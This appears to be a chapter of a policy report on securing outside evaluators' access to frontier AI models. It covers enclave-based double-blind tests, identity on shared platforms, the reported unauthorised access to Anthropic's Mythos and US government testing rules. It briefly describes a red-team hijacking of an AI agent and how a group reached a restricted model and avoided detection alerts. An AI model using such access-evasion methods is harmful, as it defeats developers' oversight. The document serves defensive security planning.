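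They describe seven categories of risk. Model theft means obtaining a working copy of a model, while capability reconstruction means learning enough about how the developer built it to make a similar one. Model manipulation is tampering that permanently changes how the model behaves. In a jailbreak or safety bypass, an attacker gets around the safeguards but leaves the model unchanged. The remaining categories are accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access persistence. They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible result of these risks.

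Their access-risk matrix sets these risks against the kinds of access an evaluator might have:

| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
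| Model internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

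A dash means no rating. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, "medium" that it makes the harm noticeably easier, and "low" that it contributes only a little or indirectly. The ratings therefore do not estimate how often an attack will happen.

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every kind of access carries some risk and that permission to change a model's internals carries the most. Sending prompts and reading answers is among the least risky kinds overall, although it is rated "high" for safety bypass. E has asked the red-teamer to get past the safeguards, so that rating is a reason to protect her transcripts rather than to deny her access.

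The ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements. The paper calls them indicative and says that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. Most of its real examples did not involve evaluators. P could use the matrix as a checklist when A and E negotiate, but shouldn't add up the ratings as though they were scores.

Hurel and colleagues' first recommendation on the study's summary page is not to let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation. The published recommendations don't read as tilted towards caution, although Google's support and the presence of developers could have had that effect.

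### Stolen credentials and access persistence

Hurel and colleagues call stolen credentials and access persistence cross-cutting because both make other attacks worse at every level of access. A thief who takes over V-417 can do whatever its access level allows, and if P also forgets to close the account, the thief has months instead of days to do so.

The study's matrix is less consistent on this than its text. It gives no rating for access persistence in three of its eight rows, including the one for read-only access to a model's internals, yet an evaluator who could still read the weights after a project ended would have more time to steal them. The matrix also has no rating for stolen credentials in the row for connected tools, although another table in the study links the two. P should treat these gaps as oversights and apply the controls to every account.

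| Risk | Technical controls | Procedures | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Multi-factor login, hardware security keys, least privilege | Security training, monitoring for unusual activity, a security standard for outside access | Notice of breaches, joint security standards, a security assessment of the evaluator before access begins |
| Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically | Regular checks of who has access, a checklist for ending access, exit procedures | An end date, agreed steps for termination, a search for dormant accounts |

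Federal agencies have used most of these controls for years, so evaluators and developers don't have to invent them. The study makes the developer responsible for the technical controls and shares the rest between developer and evaluator. It assigns nothing to a neutral operator or to a contractor such as V. In our example, P runs the login system and V is the first to know when the red-teamer leaves, so the contracts must assign the related controls to P and V by name.

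### Tests inside sealed hardware

Login controls can limit who uses a model, but an evaluator still has to send its secret questions to a machine that someone else controls. Confidential computing addresses this problem with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted by the processor so that the machine's owner can't read the data inside.

A and E also need to know what the enclave will do with their secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how they can check this through attestation. As the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of its software, a digital fingerprint that would change if the software changed. The processor signs these hashes with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.

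A and E each include a new random number in their request so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one. They then compare the signed fingerprints with the ones they expect. If everything matches, they send their secrets over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

A fingerprint only helps if A and E know which software it represents. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from its public source code and get the same fingerprint. The lowest layers are the chip maker's secret code, so A and E have to trust the chip maker for those.

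*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposed using this method to run safety tests and publish signed results in a public register, and tried it with a prototype on Amazon's cloud. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports broad agreement among researchers that secure infrastructure can allow deeper access, but notes a gap between what is possible and what anyone has put in place.

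### The double-blind pilots

In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, makes software called PySyft that organises such tests. The procedure would work like this for A and E:

1. A prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. E prepares its questions and scoring code.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a rented machine. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no special view of what is inside.
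3. Each checks the enclave's signed fingerprints.
4. If their programs have to fit together, each can supply a dummy version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real material and code. Either may hide parts of its code that contain trade secrets, but the hidden parts can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
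7. The enclave runs the test only after both have approved, and sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried an early version in 2024 with the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset. The trial helped them test the method, but neither organization used any secret material in it.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that Google DeepMind had carried out double-blind evaluations with a private model and private tests. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. No model had processed those questions before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test on harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation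 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

The pilots protected the questions better against accidents than against a determined developer. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave is trustworthy as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude. Here the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI also could not inspect everything, because part of the code that ran the model was secret and removing it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

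Google had little reason to cheat in a public demonstration, and the enclave should prevent the questions from accidentally entering Google's training data. For a test whose result could delay a valuable product, E should want the enclave to run on a cloud that A does not own, which P could provide.

The pilots also used a fairly small model that customers could already buy. An unreleased frontier model could need many linked machines, and Trask and colleagues describe using them as the next step. They found that computing cost was no longer the main obstacle, and that most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. This is likely to burden our red-teamer, who decides what to ask next after reading each answer. She would need new approval whenever she changed her method, unless A approved a program that let her choose her questions as she went.

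### Looking inside without taking the weights

The double-blind pilots exposed only the model's answers, so they don't meet Apollo's request for access to internal calculations. A 2026 proposal, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, describes a "glass-box" design that might meet it, with three parts that would work in sequence.

The developer would load its model weights into an enclave, and both sides would verify the software. The evaluator would then send requests through a standard interface, which could return selected internal signals but never the weights. Every result would pass through a checkpoint that limits what leaves the enclave.

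The limit is important because internal signals can gradually reveal a model. Suppose a model has 744 billion weights stored at one byte each, so a full copy takes up 744 gigabytes. If the checkpoint releases at most one gigabyte a day, E could take out 20 gigabytes in 20 business days, less than 3% of a full copy. This would prevent E from simply copying the weights, but it would do less to protect a small secret, such as the design of a safety filter, which might fit on one page. Someone would therefore have to check the content of the results as well as their size.

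According to the proposal, the underlying hardware is ready for use, but developers still have to build and test the interface. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tried part of a similar design. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the think tank ran GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with tools that record the model's internal calculations. The enclave made the model run about 33% slower with these tools and about 7% slower in ordinary use. Most of the delay came from the tools making the main processor send the graphics chips many small instructions, because the enclave has to encrypt each exchange.

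A third more running time seems acceptable if A would otherwise refuse the test. But McCann-Sayles and Verma, who report the figures from Pour Demain's trial, work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave. The figures also measure speed rather than resistance to attack, and nobody has yet shown that the checkpoint can stop a skilled evaluator from extracting a closed model's secrets.

### The identity checks that remain

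Attestation can establish which software is running, but not who is using it. In a double-blind evaluation, E's approval counts no matter who sends it. Without breaking the encryption, an attacker with E's login could approve code that leaks the questions, and one with A's login could approve a program that copies out the weights.

Everyone who can approve code therefore needs a unique account, a proven identity and a phishing-resistant login. A and E should each require two of their own staff to approve any program that handles their secrets. The red-teamer could write test code under V-417, but she shouldn't be able to approve it. P should record who approved each program and who received the results, but not the questions.

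An enclave helps prevent lingering access because the parties can shut it down and delete the keys when the test ends. A forgotten account then no longer gives access to anything. E will still have the results it has already received, so the contract must still specify how E will store them and when it will delete them.

Identity proofing may matter more with an enclave than without one. If A gives E a helpful-only model and can't see the testers' questions, it can't tell whether a tester is planning a real cyberattack. P could run A's misuse checks inside the enclave and report only the matches, but the pilots did not test this. Until someone does, A has to know who the testers are before it lets them use the model.

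## Platforms that serve several developers' models, and the Mythos access of April 2026

Developers have a harder time identifying testers who use their models through another organization's service. On a model-access platform such as USAi, users prove their identity to the platform, and the developers whose models it serves may never learn who they are.

### One login, several keys

Suppose P opens a model-access platform alongside its test environment. A and B run their models on their own servers, and each has given P an API key. When the red-teamer uses the platform, a request goes through these steps:

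1. She logs in to P as V-417 with her security key.
2. She chooses A's model, and P checks that her project allows it.
3. P forwards her prompt to A with P's own API key.
4. A checks the key, charges P's account and returns the model's answer.
5. P shows her the answer and records the request under V-417.

A never sees V-417. Its records show a prompt from P, which could have come from any of P's 1,000 users.

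This makes misuse harder for A to notice. Suppose 40 people use A's model through P on an ordinary day and each sends 200 prompts, so A receives 8,000 requests from one customer. The next day, one of them sends 2,000 systematic prompts to copy the model's behaviour. P can see one account running at ten times its usual rate, but A sees only a total of 9,800 requests, which could just be a busy day. If A becomes suspicious, it can disable P's key, but that cuts off the 39 honest users as well.

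Anthropic faced a similar problem on a much larger scale in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationalities in real time. It disabled both models worldwide within hours and restored access gradually after negotiations. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office dates the suspension to 12 June and warns that customers may avoid relying on American models for critical work.

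A platform that had already checked its users' nationalities could have told Anthropic whether each user was permitted, which might have kept the permitted users connected. Many businesses have no reason to record nationality, so this would have helped only some customers.

### Passing identity to the developer

A could issue P a separate key for each user, which would let A see each user's pattern of requests and disable one key without affecting the others. But with 1,000 users and five developers, P would have to store up to 5,000 keys, and a thief who broke in could use all of them. A would also build up a history of what each person had asked.

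Signed identity statements avoid most of these problems. They are a form of federation in which P vouches for the user to A. Along with the red-teamer's prompt, P sends a short, digitally signed message such as "user 8C2F, project 31, AL1, valid only at A until 10:05". A checks the signature with P's public key and refuses the request if someone has altered the message or it has expired.

The code 8C2F is a pairwise pseudonym, so B knows her by a different code. If activity under 8C2F becomes odd, A can refuse requests from that code and tell P, which can look up the account.

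P could send the pseudonym as an unsigned label, but then anyone who stole P's API key could invent labels. If P keeps its signing key on a separate system and A refuses unsigned requests, a stolen API key is useless on its own.

| Method | Traceability | Privacy | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | A can trace a request to P, and needs P's log to find the person | A cannot tell users apart | A blocks everyone or asks P to act |
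| One key per user | A can link all of a user's requests | A can build a history of each user | A disables one key |
| Signed statements | A can link requests to a pseudonym, and P can name the person | P decides how much A learns about the user | A refuses one pseudonym, or P stops signing for that user |

A shared key is probably adequate for office work with public models if P keeps good logs. For an unreleased or helpful-only model, A should insist on signed statements from P. A would still depend on P, because an attacker who took over P's signing system could invent users. At AL3, A could also require the red-teamer to prove that she holds her own registered key.

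None of these methods hides the prompts from A, because A's servers have to process them. Some customers therefore negotiate zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers. This helps E keep its test questions private but leaves A with little data for investigating incidents.

OpenAI has been cautious about this combination. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI may limit zero data retention for its more permissive cyber models, especially for customers on third-party platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose of a request.

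Anthropic introduced a possible compromise in September 2026. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). On a shared platform, such monitoring would work best if each alert included a request number that the platform could match to an account. Otherwise the developer might know that someone using P's key had misused the model, without having the text or the user's name.

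### USAi and GenAI.mil

USAi's users are federal agency staff, so under OMB's policy on phishing-resistant login they should be using an identity card or a security key to log in to it. USAi has a console that reports on their use of the models, so it must keep at least some usage records. The console's existence doesn't establish whether OpenAI or Google receives an identifier for each person, how long GSA keeps the prompts, or which administrators can read them.

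USAi's API can put a second layer between the developer and the user. Suppose an agency connects its own document-search tool to USAi, and 300 employees use the tool. If the tool has a single key, GSA can identify only the tool, and the developer can identify only USAi. To trace a harmful prompt to an employee, investigators would need the agency's log as well as GSA's. A signed statement would help only if the agency's tool created one and USAi passed it on.

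The Pentagon opened its own platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 for military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. Users log in with the Common Access Card, the military version of the PIV card. The platform started with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon later announced that it would add models from xAI and OpenAI. The Pentagon has cleared the platform for controlled unclassified information.

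The card gives GenAI.mil strong evidence of who is using the platform, but the developers don't necessarily receive names. The Pentagon would have good reason to withhold them, because a record of which officers ask about which subjects could be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Pseudonyms would let developers report misuse without learning who was responsible.

Agencies don't usually publish the full security plans and test results for such systems because these could help an attacker, so outsiders can't use them to check how either platform handles identity. A developer that wants to know should ask before it supplies a model, and put the answer in the contract.

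### What FedRAMP approval covers

A FedRAMP authorisation applies to a particular cloud service within a defined boundary, meaning the machines, software and connections that the security assessment covers. It gives agencies evidence that the provider has the controls required for its class. Agencies can reuse this evidence instead of repeating the whole assessment, but each still decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

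The boundary is especially important for a platform that forwards prompts. If P's gateway is inside the boundary and A's servers are outside it, P's authorisation does not cover what happens to a prompt once it reaches A. An agency needs to check this for each model, since models on the same platform may run in different places.

The authorisation also leaves the agency to choose which employees get accounts, give them suitable permissions and report when they leave. FedRAMP's identity controls require P to know its own users but not to identify them to A. An assessment of the cloud service's security does not test whether a model gives dangerous answers. P could have a valid authorisation and still let every user reach a model that A meant for only ten of them.

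### Trusted Access for Cyber

Developers running their own restricted programmes have had to decide whether to vet people or organisations. OpenAI vets both in Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Requests from defenders of computer systems can look like those from attackers, because both need to find flaws. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the programme as an "identity and trust-based framework" for giving stronger cyber abilities to the right people.

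In April, OpenAI added further tiers for users who authenticate themselves as defenders. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained for additional cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to expand access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

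Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals undergo a government ID check and "know your customer" checks through Persona, an identity verification company. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a passkey held on a physical device. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT but lose the extra access. OpenAI accepts compatible security keys of any brand.

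Organisations can request access for a whole team. According to its *Trusted Access for Cyber* help pages, OpenAI ties a company's approval to a workspace or an API organisation, the account under which the company's software calls the models. The company has to control who can use them. If it forgets to remove a former employee, she may keep the extra access even though OpenAI was right to approve the company.

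If OpenAI approved P's API organisation, P would have to make sure that only suitable users reached the more permissive model. The red-teamer's personal verification with OpenAI would not automatically apply on P's platform, because P sends requests to OpenAI under its own key.

Vetting individuals makes it easier to hold them responsible, but it can't reveal what they will do later, as in the case of Linwei Ding, whose identity Google knew.

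### Project Glasswing

Anthropic took a more restrictive approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. The model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in testing and could write working attacks, so Anthropic did not release it to the public. Instead it offered the model for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing.

The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and announced that about 150 more organisations would join. Excluding legitimate defenders would therefore have hindered efforts to find serious flaws.

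Glasswing admitted organisations, each of which could have many users. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people probably had access across the first 40 or so companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that Lindner considered a leak almost inevitable. Lindner's figure is an outsider's guess, but it would take only 60 users at each of 50 organisations to reach 3,000.

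The unofficial guide *How to Use Claude Mythos* (mythos.one, 2026) reports that Anthropic later added the Cyber Verification Program, an access route for vetted cyber defenders. The guide also reports that, as of September, only US organisations could get access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic also monitored how partners used Mythos Preview. An unofficial summary of its technical report, *Project Glasswing*, describes classifiers that monitored for misuse but did not block trusted partners' exchanges. Not blocking is reasonable for defenders whose normal work resembles an attack, but someone then has to read the alerts quickly and be able to trace them to a person.

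### The reported access to Mythos

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documentation it had viewed. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but the only evidence of its motives is its own account.

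Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces more of Bloomberg's account. The person evaluated Anthropic's models for a contractor, which Bloomberg did not name for security reasons, and so already had permission to use the company's models and evaluation software. The group combined this access with an educated guess about where Anthropic had put the new model.

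Anthropic confirmed to CBS News only that it was looking into a report of unauthorised access through one of its third-party vendor environments, meaning systems that an outside supplier uses for its work with Anthropic (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). It said it had found no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems.

| Point | Bloomberg's account | Anthropic's statements |
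|---|---|---|
| Access to Mythos Preview | Began on 7 April and was continuing two weeks later | Investigated the report and later said it had revoked the access |
| Route | A contractor's existing permission, plus a guess about the model's location | A third-party vendor environment |
| Other unreleased models | The group could use several | Not confirmed |
| What the group did | Simple tasks such as building websites | Not confirmed |
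| Anthropic's own systems | No claim that the group broke into them | No evidence of any effect |

On 28 April, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), a state body, put the number of unauthorised users at three in *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), based on public reporting. It also relayed Anthropic's statement that the company had revoked the access and had no other access-control concerns.

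Cal-CSIC summarised other people's reports and did not investigate the incident itself. It dates the model's release to 14 April, a week later than other accounts. Anthropic's assurance, as Cal-CSIC relays it, does not directly address the claim about other unreleased models. Anthropic does not appear to have published a technical explanation of the failure.

### The earlier breach at Mercor

The group's guess relied partly on information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI models and works with several leading developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that attackers got into Mercor through a compromised version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool. They allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including job candidates' personal information. Meta paused its contracts with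 Mercor, and several groups of users sued.

LiteLLM lets a program call many developers' models through one interface, so it does a similar job to P's gateway. Software like this needs particular care because it may hold keys for several developers. P should keep those keys in a separate protected store and check updates to the gateway before installing them.

The Mercor breach reportedly revealed how Anthropic had named or arranged other models, which made Mythos easier to find, but the breach did not itself give the group permission to use it. Developers should expect such details to leak, since suppliers, former staff and public code can all reveal them. Keeping a model's location secret may delay an intruder, but A should set the model's permissions as though everyone knew where it was.

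### Stolen, shared or misused

News reports disagree about the contractor's credentials. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* (2026), a post by a security vendor, calls the credentials "compromised", which suggests theft. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) points to shared accounts and API keys.

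Bloomberg's account best fits misuse by the credential holder, because its source had valid permission to use other Anthropic models and took part in the effort. The holder may also have shared access, since other members of the group used Mythos too. The quoted parts of Bloomberg's report don't show that anyone stole the credentials from an unwilling contractor, and Anthropic has not publicly said which of these happened.

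Whether access was stolen or shared affects which remedy would have worked. A phishing-resistant login would hinder a thief, but not a contractor who logs in with her own key and lets friends use the session. Unique accounts would at least help investigators identify her.

Automatic expiry would have helped only if the contractor's work had ended. The Next Web describes the contractor as currently employed, so the access had probably not outlasted the job.

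### Which controls would have stopped it

Per-model authorisation is the control that most likely failed. The contractor was authorised to use some Anthropic models, but nobody has reported that they had permission to use Mythos. A system that checked each request against a list of people approved for that model should have refused the group's requests, however they found the model. P's attribute-based rule does this by requiring the user and the model to belong to the same project.

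In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, Shane Fry, the chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, gave a similar explanation, saying that users with access to one model could reach another too easily. Fry was commenting on the same public reports, so his informed opinion doesn't confirm Bloomberg's account.

| Control | Likely effect on the reported access |
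|---|---|
| Per-model authorisation | Stops it, unless the contractor's account had permission for Mythos |
| Owner consent | Stops it if Anthropic gives consent for each model separately |
| Device binding | Stops group members who use unapproved computers, but not the contractor |
| Usage alerts | Shorten it if they look at who is using the model as well as at the prompts |

Requiring the owner's consent would have worked only if consent was specific to each model. Anthropic owned the model and had approved the vendor. If it treated that approval as consent to everything the vendor's accounts could reach, a further consent check would have passed. Anthropic would have needed to list which of its models the vendor could use, and to leave each new model off the list until someone added it.

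Device binding ties an account to particular computers. It could have kept the rest of the group out if they had copied the contractor's credentials to their own machines, but it would not have stopped the contractor from using an approved laptop or running prompts for the others. The vendor would also have had to enforce device binding on every route to the model, including automated scripts.

Alerts triggered only by dangerous prompts would probably have missed this group. Its members reportedly avoided cybersecurity questions and built simple websites to escape Anthropic's notice. But any use of Mythos from a contractor's account was suspicious if the contractor had no part in Glasswing. An alert for any user not on the approved list would produce few false alarms.

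If Anthropic had such a list, it could have blocked everyone else. The alert is still worth having as a second check, especially if it runs on a separate system. If a mistake in the gateway's settings let an unapproved user in, the alert could reveal the access within minutes instead of two weeks.

P can check for this mistake before A's next model goes online. If P has 200 contractor accounts and none should reach the model, it can send a harmless test request with each account's permissions and confirm that all 200 requests fail. It should repeat the test whenever someone changes the gateway or adds a model. A's contract with V should require the same test in any environment that V runs, because A's gateway can't block requests that bypass it.

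## Government and embedded testers, 2024 to 2026

The contractor in the Mythos case was an outsider with an account for legitimate work. Government testers are in a similar position, but developers often give them models that customers aren't allowed to use. Since October 2026, some independent evaluators have also worked in a developer's offices, on the developer's computers.

### The US testing agreements

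The US government tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

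On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can measure capabilities that safeguards could hide. The agreements also cover testing after release and work in classified environments.

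OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user, and then attacked the released version. CAISI's team found two previously unknown flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. When the team combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

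NIST has disclosed less about how it manages the testers. The figure of 40 evaluations shows that CAISI tests regularly, but it does not show how many people had accounts or how quickly CAISI closed them.

Evaluators from across government may take part, which makes those questions harder. If eight agencies each lend CAISI testers, CAISI depends on eight personnel offices to report departures, just as P depends on V. Each tester's federal identity card should show who she is, but CAISI needs its own project list to know that she is working on A's model.

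The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In October 2026, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training and testing.

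### Getting access to classified material

Under Executive Order 13526, which Obama signed in 2009, a person must meet three conditions to read classified information. A federal identity card does not entitle anyone to read it.

| Condition | How a person meets it | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | An agency investigates her background and decides that she is eligible | That she needs any particular file |
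| Need to know | Someone with authority over the information decides that her official task requires it | That she is trustworthy |
| Nondisclosure agreement | She signs a legal promise to keep the information secret | That she will keep the promise |

Suppose our red-teamer joins a classified test of whether A's model can plan cyberattacks. She holds a Top Secret clearance, the highest of the three levels, and has signed the agreement. She still can't read the results of a chemistry test on B's model, even if they are only Secret, because her task does not require them. If her manager needs the cyberattack results but has no clearance, he can't read them.

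P could build these conditions into its access rule. Condition 1, which requires an assignment to the project, already works as a need-to-know check. A classified version would add two more, where m can be a file of results as well as a model:

```
  8. Clearance    clearance(u, t) ≥ classification(m)
  9. Secrecy      u has signed the nondisclosure agreement
```

Clearance goes further than identity proofing because a background investigation also examines matters such as the red-teamer's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. Classified systems run on separate networks in controlled rooms, and the agencies that use them must have insider-threat programmes. Anyone who leaks material from these systems may face prosecution.

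As the Manning case showed, though, a clearance protects A's model only if the system also enforces need to know for each file.

The clearance system shuts out many good testers. US clearances are for citizens, with rare and limited exceptions for foreigners with special expertise. Nobody can apply alone, because an agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the application. Independent researchers without a sponsor are therefore excluded, as is anyone who works under a pseudonym.

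Some of A's own engineers may also be excluded. If the test shows how A's model attacks a power grid and the government classifies the result, an engineer without a clearance can't read it, even if she is the person who has to fix the model. CAISI should therefore prepare an unclassified summary that she can act on, and A should have a few cleared staff to check that the summary is fair.

Classified testing also requires the government to hold a copy of A's model inside the classified environment. A classified network has no ordinary internet connection, so testers can't send prompts to A's usual servers. The government's test questions are well protected from A, but A can no longer see who is using the copy or switch it off. A's agreement needs to cover who may copy the weights, when the government must delete them and what proof of deletion A will receive.

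### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to create a process for government access to the models most capable of cyberattacks.

The process begins with a classified set of tests. The Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The definition is based only on cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Because the tests are classified, developers should expect to ask the government whether a model qualifies, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

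The order also directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would receive it early. This section of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence for new models.

The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Some accounts incorrectly count the 30 days back from public release, which comes later. If a developer plans to give its model to partners on 1 December, the government could start testing on 1 November, and public release might follow in January.

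Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the full window would roughly match the EU Code's 20 business days. But "up to" sets a maximum, so offering three days would still comply with the order.

The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Including insider risk is useful because government testers could themselves misuse a model. The order does not turn these requirements into rules for accounts.

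| Question | What section 3 provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model? | The federal government, then trusted partners | Which agencies, and whether their contractors may take part |
| How do they log in? | Appropriate cybersecurity | Identity proofing, unique accounts and the strength of the login |
| What can they reach? | "Access" to the model | Prompts, internal calculations or weights, and with which safeguards |
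| When does access end? | A window of up to 30 days before partners receive the model | Whether testers keep their accounts afterwards |
| Who monitors them? | Appropriate insider-risk protection | Who keeps the logs and who may read them |

Existing rules fill some of these gaps. An agency that runs the model on its own system must follow FISMA and OMB's policy on phishing-resistant login for staff. If the testers log in to A's servers instead, A will probably have to set many of the rules itself.

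A also needs its own contract because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If an agency ignored the insider-risk condition and a tester leaked the model, A could not rely on the order to sue.

### Who counts as a trusted partner

Latham & Watkins points out that the order never defines "other trusted partners". It gives only their purpose, which is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another section directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Its examples of operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

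There is a good case for including them, because attackers with similar models may target them, but they are also among the organisations least likely to have staff who can manage accounts carefully. If the government chose 200 partners and each had 25 users, 5,000 people would have early access to a model that the NSA considers unusually good at cyberattacks.

Approving an organisation, as Glasswing did, does not determine which of its people may log in. P could help by giving every user a unique account with an end date and letting the hospital's staff use the model only to check the hospital's own software. The hospital would then need only one reliable person to confirm each month who still works there.

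### The framework nobody can read

The government finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, a White House official said in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House arranged to brief companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta on 4 August. It did not tell the public what the framework contains.

The government had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and companies did not have to disclose whether they were taking part. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records. The government handed over 132 pages with nearly all the substance blacked out, as Marcus (2026) described on 15 September in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. There was still no sign of publication by early December.

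Nobody outside the process can check whether the framework contains good rules on accounts, monitoring and the choice of partners, and a developer that missed the briefing can't prepare to meet its requirements. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition from the left and right has called for the framework to be published.

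The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that officials publish their criteria for choosing partners and use outside assessors. Published criteria would let a rejected company see which condition it had failed. The assessors could check that officials applied the same conditions to every company, including those with White House connections.

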